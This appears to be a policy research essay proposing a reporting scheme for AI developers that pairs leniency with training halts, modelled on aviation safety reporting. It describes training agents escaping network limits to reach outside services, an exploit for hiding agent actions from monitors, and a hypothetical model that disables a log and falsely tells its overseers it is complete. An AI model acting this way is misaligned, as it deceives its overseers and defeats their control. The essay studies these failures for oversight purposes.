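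The same problem affects rewards other than leniency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposed that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. This would give developers a reason to report, but it would work best for findings that a developer loses little by sharing. A developer could keep its access by reporting only those, unless the rules also specified which findings it had to include.

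### What the numbers leave out

In the illustration, misalignment harms the developer only if someone else discovers it. A real developer also has its own reasons to test and repair a deceptive model. These are weaker reasons to report, because it can make the repair privately, but they do reduce the extra cost of reporting. If the developer would have paused voluntarily at a cost of 80, an official halt costing 100 adds only 20. That is still more than the 12 it would expect to lose by concealing the problem, if discovery would still bring the full halt.

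The timing of a halt could matter more. The illustration assumes that a later halt costs the same as an early one, but by then a developer may have built products and further research on the model. If a later halt would cost 1,000, concealment costs 0.1 × (1,000 + 20) = 102 on average, and the waiver alone is enough to make reporting cheaper. But the developer would have to take that later cost seriously, and its managers may care more about losing their lead this year.

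Tests can also raise false alarms. If one finding in five came from a fault in the test, the developer would sometimes halt a sound model, and this risk would make it more reluctant to run sensitive tests. A quick way to overturn mistaken findings would make false alarms less disruptive without weakening the response to real problems.

People within a company also have different incentives. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch may hide a finding that the company would be better off reporting. The engineer who made the finding may care more about the danger than the schedule. If she can safely tell someone outside the company, outsiders are more likely to learn of any finding that she and her colleagues know about.

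## How could the report be protected while the halt still takes effect?

Protecting the report while still enforcing the halt would probably take three separate bodies: one to receive reports, one to order halts and one to punish. Only the body that punishes would promise leniency, so a developer could escape a fine and still have to stop training.

Aviation has most of the parts needed to protect a report while the halt takes effect. Proposals for AI contain similar parts, but none combines leniency with a halt. GovAI and IAPS suggest safe harbours without a halt, while the FRONTIER Act would allow a halt but waive no penalties. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) argues that a reporting system for AI must align the incentives of the people involved, which is harder when a report leads to a halt. The following design combines aviation's parts in a way that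 nobody has tried, and its deadlines and numbers are only suggestions.

### Who receives, who halts and who punishes

The receiving office would do the job NASA does in aviation reporting. Its analysts would read the report, question the developer's engineers and look for the same fault at other companies. Unlike NASA, it would have to name the model when it passed on the hazard, because nobody can halt a model without knowing which one it is.

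The authority that orders halts would act as the FAA does when it issues an airworthiness directive. It would need evidence of danger but not of a broken rule, and it could not waive a halt in exchange for the developer's cooperation. Its staff should not also decide on leniency. In the Southwest case, one inspector handled both the airline's disclosure and the question of grounding its aircraft, and the aircraft kept flying.

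The enforcement agency could fine a developer, suspend its permission to train large models or take it to court. It could not use the report, or anything it learned from the report, against the developer that filed it. Nor could it treat a halt notice as an independent source of evidence, because then every halt would remove the report's protection.

| Body | Closest part of aviation | What it would see | What it could not do |
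|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | NASA | The whole report | Punish anyone or order a halt |
| Halt authority | The FAA when it grounds aircraft | The hazard, the model and the developer | Punish anyone or waive a halt as a reward |
| Enforcement agency | The FAA when it fines or suspends | Evidence from other sources | Use the report |

The pilots' version of this ban suits AI better than the airlines' version, because developers would hesitate to report doubtful cases if rejected reports could be used as evidence against them. The ban would not cover reports that contain deliberate lies.

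A developer might try to exploit the ban by attaching all its logs to the report. The ban should therefore cover only what the developer writes or says for the report. Enforcers who learn of the problem in another way could still demand the original records.

Developers have some reason to want such a ban. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If some of those incidents came from OpenAI's own disclosures, other developers may disclose less.

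IAPS also suggests removing details that would tie damaging information to a particular company. That could work for findings that do not lead to a halt. But people would notice if a frontier developer stopped training, so a halted developer would have to rely on the ban.

If the United States halted a model under a confidential scheme, China would have little reason to believe the halt had happened, and vice versa. The halt authority could publish the developer's name, the model, the date and the work that had to stop, while keeping the report confidential. Foreign inspectors might then check that the computers were idle or doing permitted work.

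This reply rests on argument, and the available evidence is discouraging. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people run finished models, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings do not cover training, but a state with those abilities could probably disguise a training run too. Keeping the report confidential is therefore a fairly small part of the problem.

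### What the developer gets

A developer that met the conditions would face no fine or suspension over the misalignment or the honest mistakes behind it. The waiver would not cover crimes. Like the pilots' version, it would also exclude accidents, which here would mean events that seriously harmed people or organisations outside the company. Victims could still sue, using evidence other than the report.

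OpenAI would probably not have qualified for a waiver for the Hugging Face breach under these terms. That weakens the incentive to report such events, but the victim can often report them, as Hugging Face did. Leniency is more useful for internal test results, because the company may be the only one that knows about them.

Excluding accidents also partly answers the objection that large companies do not deserve immunity. AI Central's September 2026 commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, for example, complains that the regulatory response to the Hugging Face breach came largely from the companies whose engineering had caused it. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. These people might accept immunity if they could see that the halt was strict and that victims kept their claims, but this is a guess, since they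 were not asked about immunity.

### What it must do in return

The conditions come mostly from the FAA's program for airlines:

1. The developer notifies the receiving office within 24 hours of the finding and sends a full account within ten business days.
2. The account is complete. It includes earlier warning signs and tests that gave a different result.
3. The developer preserves the evidence, including checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), logs and training records.
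4. The developer has already stopped training the model when it reports.

The 24 hours would start when a result met a published halt trigger, even if the engineers still suspected a faulty test. The developer could say so in its notice without admitting anything.

The third condition follows the federal guidance of October 2026. Hoefer notes that the guidance also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with, a root-cause analysis and a report on what happened. OpenAI's guidelines from the previous month recommend write-once storage for records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would prevent anyone from editing the records later, even by accident.

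The fourth condition addresses the risk that a developer might report to buy time, keeping officials busy with paperwork while it continued training. Southwest kept flying its aircraft while it assured the FAA that it was complying. An outside evaluator should therefore confirm within a day that training has stopped, and the developer should agree to suspend the time limit for enforcement, as aircraft manufacturers do. The Southwest case shows what can happen without such a check, but the claim that the check would work rests on argument rather than evidence.

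Lower penalties might also make developers careless. Kaplow and Shavell's model gives a theoretical reason to think developers would still take care, because one that reports would still lose training time. No AI regulator has offered the bargain, so there is no evidence from AI on whether this holds. The waiver should at least exclude recklessness and gross negligence, and the regulator should be able to refuse it to a developer that reports the same fault again without having corrected it.

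A generous waiver could also attract many trivial reports. At least one airline encouraged this in the 1970s by giving its pilots blank forms. But NASA handles about 100,000 reports a year, so an office that deals with a handful of companies should be able to manage the volume. A developer might do more damage by hiding one serious finding among hundreds of small ones. The violations that companies disclosed to the EPA were mostly minor, which gives this concern some support. The waiver should therefore cover only what the report clearly describes, and a finding that meets a halt trigger should go in a separate, mandatory report. Smaller oddities could go through a voluntary channel.

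### Training against a detector

A developer would forfeit the waiver if it lied to the receiving office, destroyed evidence, kept training the halted model, punished an employee for reporting, or knowingly trained the model against a detector, meaning a test or monitor that reveals misalignment.

This rule has to be narrow, because developers routinely penalise bad behaviour in training and should. OpenAI's guidelines recommend adjusting graders, the programs that score a model's work, to penalise attempts to hack a test environment. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to evade the monitors that read that reasoning.

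The rule could likewise let a developer penalise what a model does, but require the developer to keep the monitor that reads the model's reasoning out of the scoring. The developer would also have to reserve some tests for checking repairs and never train on them.

Suppose an engineer connects the wrong file and a grader reads the model's reasoning for a week. If the company reports the mistake, it keeps the waiver, as a pilot would after an honest error, but it can no longer cite the monitor as evidence that the model is safe, because the training has compromised that monitor. If the company did the same thing deliberately after a finding and then reported that the monitor had flagged nothing, it would lose the waiver.

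### Who would find the misalignment?

A waiver does not make a developer look for misalignment, and in the earlier numerical illustration even a heavy penalty for concealment did not. The regulator would therefore have to require tests at fixed points, for example before each large increase in the computing power used for training. A developer that skipped a test would face the same penalty as one that hid the result.

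OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But a developer can prepare for a test it knows about, and a model may behave better when it recognises one. OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a rate at which work must stop. Outside evaluators could also bring tests that the company's staff had never seen.

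A pilot review at OpenAI provides some direct evidence that outsiders find things a developer has missed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary that the company could redact.

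In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its published findings because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

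Employees also cannot talk to the evaluators freely. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

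These terms might be adequate for research, but an engineer who wants to report her manager needs a more private channel. The evaluators would also need a duty to tell the receiving office about anything that met a halt trigger, regardless of their contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The waiting period addresses a danger that the Southwest case exposed. The paper also recommends standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

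Under OpenAI's September framework, researchers report misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This internal channel should catch many problems. But those leaders work for the company that would have to halt, so employees also need to be able to write directly to the receiving office.

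The office could handle an employee's report much as NASA handles a pilot's, returning the part with her name as proof that she filed it. Removing her name may not hide her identity if only three people saw the test result she reported, so the office should use the report to decide what evaluators inspect next and avoid quoting it. The law would still have to protect her from dismissal in case her employer guessed that she filed it.

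The developer should not automatically lose its waiver because of her report. The regulator could make the same exception the FAA makes for ASAP reports, provided the developer's own 24 hours had not run out. Without this exception, managers would have a reason to let fewer people see test results.

### How much work should stop?

A halt could stop all of a developer's frontier training or only the affected model. It could also start as a short provisional measure while independent reviewers decide what to do next.

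| Type of halt | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic full halt | Catches a fault that several models share | A false alarm stops everything, which discourages sensitive tests |
| Short provisional halt | Stops work before anyone is certain, at limited cost | Needs reviewers who are available and quick |
| Halt limited to the affected model | Other work continues | May miss related models |

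OpenAI tried the limited version in the summer of 2026, when one of its internal models, built for long tasks, failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

Halting only the first model involved in the September incident would have left others running with the same weakness. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network's restrictions, and that OpenAI later found other agents had reached outside services through the same kind of gap. It adds that OpenAI's monitors had rated some of these cases less seriously than they should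 have.

The incident also supports an automatic stop. In August, OpenAI said it expected its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Yet the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then revised its procedures, and its guidelines now propose that the alert system itself pause the run.

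The best design is probably a provisional halt that starts automatically and covers the affected model and any other model that shares the suspected cause, which might be a base model, training data or a grader. The halt would last 14 days unless the halt authority ended or extended it. Safety research on the stopped models could continue.

This would also limit the damage from false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has five alarms in a year, four of them false, and that the real problem takes 30 days to resolve. If every alarm brought a fixed 30-day halt, the developer would lose 150 days. If reviewers cleared each false alarm in five days, it would lose 20 days to the false alarms and 30 to the real problem, or 50 in total. The saving depends on reviewers being able to recognise false alarms quickly.

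The developer should not clear its own alarms. Mediafax reports that before the September pause, OpenAI sometimes took an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not reached the internet, even though its requests had gone out. This is good evidence for requiring a second opinion, but there is no similar evidence for the 14-day limit.

### What evidence would permit a restart?

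A temporary halt could last indefinitely unless the developer knows in advance what it must show to have the halt lifted. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball complained that the US government was restricting new models without anyone knowing what would satisfy it. He predicted that it would refuse every release request until a standard existed. Ball works at OpenAI, though he was writing for himself, but his point also applies to a halt. The authority could publish the claims a developer must prove and keep some of the tests secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

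A safety case is one way to organise the proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, but a restart needs an argument about whether it is safe to keep training the system.

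OpenAI took up that question on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that make rigour harder than in aviation. The guidelines do not cover pretraining or a model's use after training, so a regulator would have to extend them to those stages.

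Apollo's assessment of OpenAI suggests what a safety case might contain. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the second and third, because clean test results and usage records are much weaker evidence if a model can plan deception without leaving a trace.

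After a misalignment finding, the developer would also have to explain the cause. It could confirm that the preserved checkpoint still misbehaves, then repeat the training without the suspected cause and see whether the misbehaviour goes away. This would be stronger evidence about the cause than further training that merely stops the flags.

*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, warns that patching each failure as it appears is like sitting on a time bomb if the underlying problem remains. The post discusses OpenAI's long-running model and praises the company for pausing it. The same objection applies to any test built from a known failure, which can show that this failure is gone but gives little evidence about the next one. Reserved tests help, but they cannot cover every form of deception.

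The developer can also test its monitors against old incidents. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its improved system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence about how the system would handle a similar attack, but weaker evidence about a new kind of attack, because OpenAI improved the system after learning how the first one worked.

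A developer can restart training after a halt without bringing back the misaligned model. If it cannot prove that a repair worked, it can abandon the model. OpenAI chose not to resume training the model from the September incident and planned a new run with more alignment work and testing.

The developer should not make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In this design, independent reviewers would test the safety case and the halt authority would decide. Its permission would lapse if an important assumption changed, much as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

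### A finding in March 2027

Suppose the scheme is in force and a developer runs a compulsory test on Monday 1 March 2027. In 6 of 400 runs, the model switches off a log and then tells its overseers that the log is complete. That meets the halt trigger. The developer cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the training run pauses automatically.

On 2 March, within its 24-hour deadline, the developer notifies the receiving office. The halt authority orders a provisional 14-day halt and publishes a short notice. The order covers the model and a second model that the developer trained with the same grader. The next day, evaluators confirm that both runs have stopped and that the developer has saved the checkpoints and logs.

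The developer sends its full account on 9 March, admitting that an engineer had noticed a missing log in February but mistook it for a software error. Because this was an honest mistake, it does not affect the waiver. By 16 March, reviewers have found that the grader rewarded logs that looked complete without checking them. The second model shows no sign of the fault in new tests, so its training resumes while the first model's remains halted.

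The developer corrects the grader, returns to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeats part of the training on a small scale, with evaluators watching. On 20 April, it submits a safety case. Evaluators then run 2,000 reserved tests and find no deception. If the model still deceived its overseers in 0.15 per cent of runs, the chance of finding no deception in 2,000 tests would be only about 5 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.15 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original test. This assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model does not recognise them as tests.

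On 4 May, the halt authority allows full training to restart, with another round of tests after two weeks. The developer has lost 64 days on its main model. It pays no fine, and neither the enforcement agency nor a private plaintiff can use its account of the February mistake.

### The same finding, concealed

Suppose that on 1 March the managers decide the test is faulty, overrule the pause and tell nobody. They lower the model's score whenever the detector flags a missing log. By 12 March the flags have stopped, and the managers take this as proof that they were right.

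The engineer who ran the test disagrees. On 15 March, she writes to the receiving office, which asks the evaluators to bring forward their next round of reserved tests without telling them why. They find deception in 9 of 600 runs, again 1.5 per cent, which shows that the training has removed the flags but not the behaviour.

On 23 March, the halt authority stops the model, the second model that shares its grader and any other model the developer has checked with the compromised detector. The developer must now build a new detector as well as repair the model, so the halt will probably last longer than 64 days. The developer has also wasted three weeks of training. If it deleted the 1 March checkpoint, it will have more trouble proving the cause and may have to start again.

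The enforcement agency can build its case from the evaluators' results and the training records, without using the engineer's letter. The developer has no waiver and faces the penalty for concealment. IAPS suggests a bond that developers pay in advance and get back gradually if they take part in good faith. This could ensure that even a young company had money at stake.

If the engineer had kept quiet and the reserved tests had missed the deception, the developer would have gained two months on a comparable developer that was honest. Its records would show one faulty test and a model that had passed every check since.
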